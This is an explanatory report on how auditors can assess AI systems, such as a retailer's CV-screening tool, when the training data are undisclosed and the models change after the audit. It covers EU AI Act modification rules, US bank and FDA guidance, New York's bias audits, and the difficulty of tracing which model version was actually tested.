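# Auditing and Certifying AI Models with Undisclosed Training Data and Changing Behaviour

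## What an audit of an AI model assumes

An audit of an AI model is an independent examination of whether the model, or a product that contains it, meets stated criteria. Employers, banks and public agencies use such models to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit, so the people affected have an interest in knowing that someone competent has checked the models. This is difficult because the companies that train the leading models mostly keep their training data private, so an auditor does not know what a model was trained on. The models also keep changing after the audit, sometimes without notice.

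A hypothetical retailer receives 1,000 applications a month for entry-level jobs and screens them with a tool bought from a software vendor. The vendor pays a large AI company, the provider, for access to a model that runs on the provider's computers, and has adapted that model using twelve months of the retailer's past applications. The tool passes 30 percent of applicants on to a recruiter and rejects the rest. Such an arrangement is ordinary. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, includes one example of a retailer with a bought-in screening system and another of a recruiting tool that sends CVs to another company's model and gets back a ranked shortlist.

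### How the tool comes to reject someone

The model starts as a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the provider runs billions or trillions of examples through it, with much of the material taken from across the internet. A language model has to predict what comes next in each example from the text so far. When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that can continue almost any text, including a CV.

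The provider makes the base model usable for customers by training it further, first on chosen examples of good answers and then by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check. The vendor then adds a smaller round of training, called fine-tuning. It uploads the twelve months of applications, each with the decision a recruiter made at the time, and the provider's training service adjusts the weights until the model tends to reproduce those decisions. The finished model depends on both the provider's data and the vendor's, but the vendor has seen only its own. Inspecting the model does not show what else it was trained on, because the weights contain no list of the training documents.

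When a new application arrives, the vendor's software extracts the text of the CV and puts it into a prompt, a prepared set of instructions that asks for a score against a job profile. It may add other documents, such as the job description or the retailer's hiring policy, that it has retrieved. It sends all of this to the provider through an API, which lets one program call another over a network. Filters on either side may block some inputs or outputs. The model writes its reply piece by piece. For each piece, it computes a probability for every possible option and picks one, often with some randomness, so the same CV might score 71 on one call and 68 on the next. The vendor's code compares the score with a cut-off and sends a rejection email to applicants below it.

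The model is the network with its weights. The system is everything that acts between the CV and the email. The distinction holds for consumer products too: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the relation as

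B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour people actually meet, M the model's weights, S the scaffolding around the model (prompt, memory, retrieval, tools, user interface) and C the context of use, meaning the users, the task and the human oversight. They ask the reader to imagine two clinics that use identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about current medications and allergies first, and it declines to recommend anything until it has them. A test of M alone gives one result for both clinics, so it cannot tell an assessor which clinic is the safer.

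The same paper reports an experiment suggesting that scaffolding does not have a predictable effect. If it did, one could test the model and add a known correction for the prompt, and the thought experiment would prove less. The researchers put three leading models into four scaffolds, and coders who did not know which scaffold was in use rated 180 transcripts. A prompt that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top of the scale on that measure and had no measurable effect on another. The result covers only one prompt and three models, but it is enough reason to give little weight to a vendor's assurance that "only the model changed, the prompt is the same".

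Hiring tools have more parts than a prompt and a model. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out that a CV parser can be unbiased when tested alone but contribute to discrimination when followed by a particular ranking algorithm and filtering threshold. Auditing each part separately would miss that discrimination.

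### Audit, validation and certification

Assurance means giving other people justified confidence, through evidence, that a system meets stated requirements. An audit is one way to provide it, and differs from ordinary testing in being independent. Diakopoulos (2026) suggests in *Auditing AI Behavior* that "evaluation" is a better word when a product team checks its own product. A separate unit inside the same company can carry out an internal audit, but outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely communicate the results, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies.

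Validation is the narrower task of checking whether a model is fit for a particular use. A model can predict well and still be unfit. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a hiring system that accurately forecasts how long people stay in a job, and an employer that treats a forecast of a short stay as a sign of poor diligence, which the system does not measure. They also raise a problem that applies directly to the retailer. A company has performance records mainly for people it hired, so a model's success in predicting those records is weak evidence that it can assess the kinds of applicants the company has always turned away. The retailer's tool learned from recruiters' past decisions, so a high rate of agreement with those decisions is evidence that it copies the recruiters' judgement, both good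 and bad.

Certification is a formal statement by a third party that requirements are met. This definition comes from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, and Gaia-X's *Certification* reproduces it for a European data-infrastructure project. The standard calls any such statement an attestation, whoever makes it. According to a note to the standard, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, such a statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Engineers use the word differently, for a signed statement, usually from secure hardware, that a particular program or model was run. Accreditation is a national body's confirmation that certifiers are competent and impartial.

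*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, defines four assurance levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor accepts more of what the company reports. At the highest, the auditor seeks enough evidence to rule out deception as well as honest error. It is useful to read any audit this way, including a modest one of a screening tool, because untested assumptions weaken confidence in its findings.

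### From a test on one day to decisions on another

Suppose an auditor assembles 400 applications from people whom experienced recruiters agree are qualified, runs them through the retailer's tool in January, and finds that it rejects 40 of them. The measured error rate is 10 percent. Nobody commissions an audit to learn about those 400 applications, though. The retailer wants to know how often the tool will reject qualified people in June. The distance between the two numbers breaks up exactly:

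June error rate − measured rate = sampling error + case gap + change gap

- Sampling error is the January tool's error rate over all the test cases the auditor might have drawn, minus the rate on the 400 actually drawn.
- The case gap is the January tool's error rate on June's qualified applicants, minus its rate over all those possible test cases.
- The change gap is the June tool's error rate on June's qualified applicants, minus the January tool's rate on the same people.

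Statistics deals well with sampling error. With 400 cases the usual 95 percent margin is about 3 percentage points either way, and with 40,000 cases it is about 0.3. But adding cases does not reduce the other two terms, the case gap and the change gap. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *ASSERT* about their own audit software: the rate it reports applies to the conversations that the audit's design generates, not necessarily to customers' use of the product. To apply the rate to real use, an auditor has to argue that both gaps are small, and each argument rests on an assumption.

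**The test cases must be new to the model.** Suppose 100 of the 400 applications were in the tool's training data with the right answer attached, and the tool gets all 100 right because it has learned them. All 40 errors then fall among the other 300, so the error rate on unfamiliar applications is 13.3 percent. A bigger test does not correct this. If a quarter of 40,000 cases are familiar in the same way, the auditor reports an error rate of 10 percent with a margin of 0.3 percentage points, while the rate on unfamiliar cases is still 13.3 percent.

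Contamination is the presence of test material in training data. In the hiring case, the provider may have collected a public set of CVs from the internet during pretraining, or an auditor who asks the retailer for real applications may receive files from the same twelve months that the vendor used for fine-tuning. Setting aside some of that year's files before training avoids the direct overlap but not every problem, since, as Mukundan and colleagues observe, a random split of one dataset can leave the same quirk in both halves. If recruiters that year favoured applicants from a nearby college for reasons unrelated to the work, the tool can learn that habit and score better on the held-back files because of it.

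When training data are undisclosed, an auditor also doesn't know what else the model learned. A test reveals only the behaviour that its cases provoke. If 300 suitable cases produce no failure, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent for cases drawn the same way. But if the model reacts badly to a phrase that appears in none of the cases, the test will not reveal it. Under the strict general rule in *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), finding no failures in a finite test is no evidence that none exist unless the tester can justify the population, the sampling and the assumed exposure. Training-data provenance, a record of where the data came from and how the developers selected and altered them, would at least suggest which phrases to try. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy,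 2026) lists provenance among the parts of model development that evaluators commonly overlook.

**The object tested must be the object used.** The formula B = f(M, S, C) shows where the two can differ. The provider can update M, and the vendor can edit the prompt in S. C can change without anyone altering the system, for example when a competitor closes a shop and a different group of people applies. CERRE's variants of its retail case include routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, an HR department that uses a settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, and a vendor that replaces the underlying model with a newer one. The HR department's changes alter no code or training data, but CERRE still counts them as a possible shift in the system's risks.

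The pass rate may not show any of this. If the vendor resets the cut-off after each update so that 30 percent still pass, both versions pass 300 of the month's 1,000 applicants. The update could still change the outcome for as many as 600 people, with 300 newly rejected and 300 newly accepted. Real updates will seldom change that many decisions, but the retailer cannot tell from the pass rate how many changed.

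An audit result can still hold after a change. Palia and colleagues at Microsoft argue that reusing old evidence needs its own justification, in which the assessor identifies which components match and which have changed, and explains what the changes could affect. They say a product may inherit a model's weakness, but the measured rate of that weakness and the conclusions drawn from it may not carry over. So the retailer can use a provider's published safety tests as a guide to what to test for.

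Repeating an audit is an unreliable way to detect change in an AI model if the method of measurement has also changed. Fogliato and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether another model had been deceptive in 120 conversations. The share of conversations judged acceptable was 80 percent with one judge and 95 percent with another, on identical transcripts. An auditor who upgrades the judge between January and June could therefore report a 15-point improvement in a tool that has not changed.

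### Who knows what, and who can change what

The retailer cannot easily test either assumption. The table shows each party's position in the retailer's case. It draws on the more general account in Sharma and Molamohammadi, who find that every party to an AI hiring system controls something but cannot see something else.

| Party | Knows | Usually cannot see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | What it trained the model on; when it updates the model | How the retailer uses the scores; who gets hired | The weights, its own filters, the way it serves the model |
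| Vendor | The prompt, the fine-tuning data, the scoring code | The provider's training data; how the tool performs in each workplace | The prompt, retrieved documents, fine-tuning, the choice of model |
| Retailer (the deployer) | Its applicants, its hires, its own settings | The vendor's algorithm; either company's training process | The cut-off, the scoring weights, the jobs it uses the tool for |
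| Applicant | Their own history and the result | The criteria and the scoring method | Their CV; they can also complain or contest the result |
| Auditor | The test results and whatever documents the others hand over | Most of the training data | Nothing in the system |

The provider knows most about the first assumption and, along with the vendor, controls much of the second. The retailer knows little about either, though it is responsible for the decisions, both to applicants and under employment law. Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that even with full cooperation, no single party sees enough to audit the whole system. That seems right for a party working alone, but it is less clear that the argument applies to an auditor to whom all the parties give access.

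An auditor needs at least black-box access, the ability to send inputs and look at outputs. Diakopoulos notes that training data and other information about how a system was developed can widen what an audit covers, and that an auditor may need access from several companies when one has built on another's model. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms see a lack of information as a barrier to their work. It attributes this to commercial confidentiality, pressure to ship products, companies not realising what risks their systems pose, and fear of handing over more than the auditor needs and weakening security.

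The retailer can require access to the vendor's prompts and fine-tuning records in its purchase contract. It has no contract with the provider, and the vendor has little leverage over the provider because it is one of very many customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that an audit of a company building on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. By that standard, the retailer's auditor could make no mistakes with the 400 applications and still have to list the provider's model as something taken on trust.

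## What the rules require when data are hidden or the model changes

An auditor who has to take the provider's model on trust still needs criteria for judging the rest of the tool, and most of these come from laws and official guidance. For each rule, it matters what someone must know about the data behind the model and which changes call for a new assessment. These requirements differ widely between the EU, the US federal government and New York, and few of the rules fit a hiring tool that one company builds on another's language model.

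### Hiring tools under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives two examples, CV-sorting software for recruitment and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. A vendor probably can't avoid the category by leaving the final decision to a recruiter, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count a tool that scores CVs for suitability as high-risk even then (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, *AI Act Update*, 2026).

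The duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which cites late technical standards and slow national preparations. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for hiring, credit and the other listed uses start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, the one on quality management. CERRE notes that the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but the legislators chose fixed dates, so the duties could arrive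 before the standards do.

Under the Act, the "provider" of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. In the hiring example, that is the vendor. The AI company is also a provider, but of a general-purpose model, so "system provider" is a clearer term for the vendor.

### What the vendor must know about data

The current data rules, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require a system provider to have suitable practices for managing its training, validation and test data. These practices cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what the developers assume the data measure, which biases are likely, and which gaps prevent compliance. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

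The vendor can do all of this for the 12,000 applications it used in fine-tuning. It can record that the retailer's recruiters supplied the labels and state the assumption that a recruiter's decision measures suitability, so that an assessor can challenge it. It can do almost none of this for the provider's pretraining data. Article 10 does not exempt data that a supplier keeps secret, and it does not specify how far up the supply chain the duty reaches when a vendor builds on someone else's model. A strict reading would require the vendor to account for billions of documents it has never seen, while a looser one would cover only the data sets it chose. Most vendors could meet only the looser reading today, but that reading leaves the least-known data unchecked.

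A written agreement could narrow the gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in July 2026, a system provider and its model supplier must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the system provider needs to comply fully. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. The requirement gives the system provider a legal argument that a small customer otherwise lacks. It doesn't guarantee much, because it doesn't fix what the model supplier must reveal about training data, and separate disclosure laws require only summaries. An assessor should ask for the agreement early, since it shows what the system provider is entitled to know.

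### When a model swap is a substantial modification

The Act's trigger for a new assessment is a "substantial modification". The definition is in Article 3(23), which the page *Article 96* reproduces, and its logic is:

substantial = not planned AND (compliance affected OR purpose changed)

A change is "not planned" if the initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the high-risk requirements, did not foresee or plan it. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. Changes to systems that continue to learn after release are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment.

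If the vendor replaces the model in the retailer's tool with a newer one, the tool's purpose is still to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. So what the rules require depends on whether the vendor planned the change and whether it affects compliance.

A vendor has some freedom to decide how broad the initial assessment is. CERRE points out that this choice is strategic, because it determines how companies along the supply chain share the burden of reassessment. The vendor could have specified which kinds of replacement it would consider, which tests a new model must pass and what limits apply to the results. Reserving the right to change models "from time to time" should not be enough, because it gives an assessor nothing to assess. The exemption for learning systems is not much help either, because the European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes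 such systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and here an engineer picked a different model. The vendor would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the definition itself.

In the definition of substantial modification, compliance "is affected" by the change, while Recital 128 requires only that the change "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A vendor who reads only the definition could run the new model on the auditor's 400 qualified applications, find that it still rejects 40, and conclude that nothing relevant has changed. But suppose 100 of the applicants are over fifty. The old model wrongly rejected 10 of them and 30 of the other 300, while the new one wrongly rejects 25 of them and 15 of the others. The overall error rate is still 10 percent, but the rate for older applicants has risen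 from 10 to 25 percent. CERRE proposes that guidelines should count significant changes in bias, robustness or interpretability as well as in ordinary performance, which would make this change of model substantial.

The recital's lower threshold makes more sense for a change this large. A vendor cannot know that compliance is unaffected until it has repeated most of the relevant tests, and by then it has done much of the work of a new assessment. CERRE is more cautious and says the answer depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment.

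The vendor of a hiring tool carries out any new conformity assessment itself. Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which does not involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to do such assessments. The Commission can change this later. The vendor can also reuse some old evidence. CERRE cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. After a model swap, those aspects might include the security of the retailer's user accounts, but not the accuracy of the scores.

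The same definition applies when the provider updates the model and the vendor does nothing, because it refers to a change in the system, whoever makes it. The vendor may not know about the update. According to CERRE, the Act largely does not specify how companies along the supply chain should notify each other of modifications, so the vendor needs a notice clause in its agreement with the provider.

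More detailed official guidance would help, and Article 96 requires the Commission to write some on substantial modification. It sets no deadline for this guidance, though it sets one of 1 August 2027 for a different set of guidelines. CERRE suggested in June 2026 that the guidance list changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical software already does. By late November 2026 the Commission appeared to have published neither a draft nor a final text, so for now assessors have to argue from the definition.

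### When the duties move to someone else

The retailer can become the system provider without writing any code. In one of CERRE's examples, an HR department starts using a screening tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE says these changes would probably count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Under Article 25, the retailer would then take on the system provider's duties, and the vendor would no longer have them for that system.

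The original vendor would still have to help. The July 2026 amendment spells out that the vendor must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so the provider of a general-purpose system may be able to avoid it. CERRE finds it unclear whether such a provider could still owe help under the separate rule on written agreements, which has no such exception.

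Smaller extensions are harder to classify. CERRE calls it ambiguous, for example, if the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies and not just entry-level ones. The use stays within the Act's recruitment category, but the tool is now applied to people and jobs that the first assessment may not have covered.

A different threshold applies to companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the lowest fallback threshold is one third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the guidelines are not binding.

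The vendor's fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Suppose each of the 12,000 applications is about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the model has 100 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.2 × 10⁷ = 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is less than 1/4,000 of the lowest fallback, but it is enough to determine whom the tool rejects. An assessor who asks about a hiring system should not accept "we are below the compute threshold" as an answer. The threshold determines who has the duties for general-purpose models, and the vendor has duties for its high-risk system whether or not it meets that threshold.

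Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, from 2 December 2027, certain deployers (users of AI systems) must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. They must update the assessment if relevant elements change. These duties apply to public bodies and to lenders that score borrowers, for instance, but not to an ordinary retailer.

### US banks and the gap for generative AI

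American bank supervisors have been checking models for longer. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their main guidance, SR 11-7 of 2011, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards, though supervisors can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

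The agencies divide validation into three parts. Take a bank that buys a statistical model for predicting which borrowers will default:

- *Conceptual soundness.* The bank examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and developmental tests. If theory is of little use, it can compare the model with others or study which inputs drive the predictions.
- *Outcomes analysis.* The bank compares predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 4 percent of a group would default and 6 percent did, the bank looks for the cause and may recalibrate the model.
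- *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank keeps checking whether the model performs as expected when its products, customers or market change.

The agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that a bank would have for its own model. They hold that the principles still apply to vendor models, and that sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance. They don't specify how much a bank must know before it may use the model. In practice, a bank can rely on outcomes analysis, which needs only the model's predictions and the bank's own loan records. That evidence has the same gap as the retailer's hiring records, because the bank sees defaults only among people to whom it lent money.

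Under SR 26-2, no particular change to a model automatically requires a new validation. The timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and on how often and how much the model changes, among other things. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, provided the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

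A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes large language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The agencies' stated reason is that these are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank replaces its statistical model with a language model that reads loan applications, the guidance no longer covers the model, and the bank probably knows far less about the training data. The bank must then decide on suitable controls under its general risk management, and fair-lending law still applies to the decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announced that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. Such a request only collects views, so it would not by itself give assessors any criteria.

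### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed procedure for changes a company can foresee. A predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews along with the device, describes modifications the manufacturer may make without a new submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for devices with AI in December 2024.

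A plan has three parts. Suppose a manufacturer sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. The *description of modifications* states that the manufacturer will retrain the software on scans from two more makes of scanner. The *modification protocol* sets out how it will collect the new scans, keep the test scans separate from the training scans, test the new version and release it. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92 of every 100 strokes and raise no more false alarms than before. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

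Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a retrained version to hospitals if it finds 94 strokes in 100 and meets the other criteria, but not if it finds only 90. Making the software look for tumours too would change its intended use and require a new submission. It is harder to prove statistically that an update stayed within its declared scope, and a single average such as 94 in 100 is not enough to do so.

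The FDA's approach resembles the AI Act's treatment of planned changes, but the FDA reviews the plan for a medical device in advance. In the EU, the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own plan and later decides whether an update falls within it. The FDA's approach also depends on the manufacturer controlling the training data and the release of new versions. A vendor that uses another company's language model controls neither, so it could write a plan for its own fine-tuning but hardly for the provider's next update.

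Even a good plan has limits when systems depend on each other. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm levels on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the scores are now distributed differently from those the makers of the other two systems used in testing, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

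### New York City's yearly bias audit

New York City has a much simpler rule, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the measure for each group is

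impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If the retailer's tool passes 180 of 500 men and 120 of 500 women, the pass rates are 36 and 24 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer can publish this figure and keep using the tool, though a low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination case.

The auditor works with records of the tool's past use, or with test data if there are too few records. The auditor does not need to know anything about the training data, so the audit is feasible even when the provider discloses nothing. But the result is narrow and does not cover, for example, age, disability, or whether the tool picks good workers.

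A new audit is due once a year, whether or not the model has changed. If the vendor swaps the model in the month after an audit and the tool then passes 200 men and 100 women, the ratio falls to 0.50, but the published summary can still show 0.67 for another eleven months.

### Government buyers and the White House Accord

The White House budget office addressed both problems in memoranda to federal agencies in April 2025. Memorandum M-25-21 covers the use of AI. If an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, such as one about a person's benefits, the agency must test the system and write an impact assessment before deployment, then monitor the system after deployment. An agency without access to the code, model or data must still test the system in some other way, for instance through black-box access. M-25-22 covers purchasing, including contract terms that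 require vendors to notify the agency before adding new AI features to a service. In December 2025, M-26-04 added documentation that agencies must get from vendors of large language models.

These memoranda do not bind state governments, whose own contracts often include little on transparency or accountability. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found that about 77 percent of the provisions in AI contracts it analysed from California, Florida and Utah were standard boilerplate, 5.3 percent dealt with transparency and 2.4 percent with fairness and accountability. Agencies may not ask about access to training data, and some contracts run for a decade or more. An auditor who arrives partway through such a contract may have no right to see anything. The proposed remedies include requiring a fact sheet from the vendor as a condition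 of the original contract and any renewal.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) is a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies that gives auditors a role. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules for auditors too, because careless audit firms can undercut those that do the work properly. The retailer could benefit indirectly if such an auditor examined how the provider documents training data and announces updates.

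For an assessor choosing criteria, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Knowledge of data | What reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (hiring from December 2027) | Origin, preparation, assumptions, biases and gaps; unclear for a supplier's pretraining data | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| SR 26-2, large US banks | An understanding of development data, with no set minimum; generative AI excluded | The bank's judgement about changes and performance |
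| FDA change control plan | How the manufacturer collects and separates training and test data | A significant change outside the approved plan |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Data for the audit only | One year since the last audit |
| Federal memoranda of 2025 | Whatever the agency can get; otherwise tests from outside | The agency's monitoring and the terms of its contract |

### Flexible criteria or fixed thresholds

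The rules differ in how much they leave to judgement. CERRE argues for flexibility because developers update AI systems constantly, and if each update risked a new round of compliance work, some companies would put off improvements, including corrections of known bias. Rigid criteria can also go out of date quickly. The American bank agencies add that a similar model can pose different risks at two banks, which is a good reason not to give both the same timetable.

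Fixed thresholds have the advantage that outsiders can check them. For example, anyone can compare the date of a New York audit with today's date. But deciding whether a change "affects compliance" requires test results that usually only the vendor has, and the vendor pays for a new assessment if the change does. This conflict of interest is greatest for hiring tools in the EU, where the vendor also assesses itself. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in fewer reassessments, gave support or input to CERRE's series of papers, though its author takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. CERRE would still accept numerical performance thresholds where they are feasible and do not favour one technology over another.

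How well a trigger for reassessment works depends largely on whether it tracks harm. Computing power does not, as the vendor's fine-tuning shows, and a yearly date does so only by chance. A limit on performance comes closer but is easy to get wrong. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment whenever an update raises the tool's error rate by more than 2 percentage points. Five updates that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate from 10 to 17.5 percent without triggering an assessment. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns about the extra cost. A cheaper correction is to compare each update with the last assessed version instead of the previous version. The second update would then show a rise of 3 points and trigger an assessment.

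Judgement seems hard to avoid in deciding whether a change matters for a particular use, but it is less necessary in deciding whether the change must be reviewed. A rule could require vendors to notify customers of every model swap and give them a fresh comparison with the last assessed version, whether or not the change counts as "substantial". Neither the AI Act nor SR 26-2 contains such a rule, so for now the retailer would have to write it into its contract with the vendor.

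## Establishing which model is being audited

A promise to report every model swap is only useful if the retailer and the vendor know which model they started with. An assessor's first step is therefore to record exactly what will answer the 400 test applications. The vendor's software selects a model by sending the provider a name, but the name alone leaves much about the model unspecified.

### What a model name fixes

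Some model names are aliases, which a provider can point to newer versions. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, the company moved the name deepseek-chat through ten releases between May 2024 and December 2025. An auditor who tested deepseek-chat in January 2025 tested DeepSeek-V3. By June the name pointed to V3-0324, which scored 59.4 on a set of competition maths problems where V3 had scored 39.6. DeepSeek announced each move, but someone reading an audit report that names only "deepseek-chat" would have to work out the version from the date. Names that include a version number can also be redirected. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and began temporarily routing requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture.

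A snapshot names one fixed version of a model, though it can look just like an alias. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a snapshot, but warns that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers, and the logic that samples text from the model's probabilities. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. In the formula B = f(M, S, C), a snapshot fixes M but only part of S.

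A change that seems minor to the provider can matter a great deal to an applicant, even if the model's weights stay the same. Suppose the provider tightens a safety classifier, which then blocks some CVs that describe weapons training, so the model never scores them. If the vendor's code treats a missing score as zero, the tool starts rejecting former soldiers.

The same weights can also run at different numerical precision. Companies often round them from 16 bits to 8 or 4 (quantisation) to save memory and computing costs. The effect is hard to predict. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that an 8-bit version of a small Llama model scored 15.2 percent on a maths benchmark, against 20.4 percent for the original, while a larger model in the same family scored about 35.6 percent either way. They also sent 100 questions to two small open models with random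 sampling switched off, and the answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from their own machines.

### What to record

An assessor should record both the model name that the vendor's software requests and the name returned, along with the date, host, and numerical precision. The record should also include the settings (such as temperature, which controls randomness), the system prompt, the input and output filters, and the sources of any retrieved documents.

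Some APIs also return a system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI (2023) described as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique* reports up to half a dozen values from a hundred identical calls. One plausible reason is that a provider spreads requests over machines with different configurations. Microsoft recommends watching the fingerprint for backend changes, and warns that setting a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable, does not guarantee identical answers. The auditor should therefore record every fingerprint seen during the test. A new value later is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model has changed.

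Auditors should also record the test procedure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators who refine their procedure during testing to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Evaluators may adapt the prompt to each model when the aim is to measure its maximum capability, but an audit of a hiring tool should use the tool's own prompt and settings.

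### The broken chain of custody

An AI audit needs a record linking the model that was evaluated to the model that now answers customers, just as a chain of custody links a blood sample in the laboratory to the crime scene. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for this link at nine providers, which sell access to their own models, and seven hosts, which serve other companies' models. Their scorecard has 29 questions for providers, covering topics such as version names, change logs, safety evaluations and support for outside monitoring, and four more for hosts.

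The nine providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points (44 percent), ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful to an assessor than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to fix an exact version | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
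| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to tie an API response to the published evaluation | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

Providers publish serious evaluations, but outsiders can't tell whether the evaluated model is the one being served. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5, which reports the model's safety tests, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. An API customer can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. If the vendor's tool uses that snapshot, the retailer's auditor cannot tell whether the card describes the same model.

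Anthropic is the partial exception. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even when a provider names the snapshot, customers have to trust the provider that an API response came from it.

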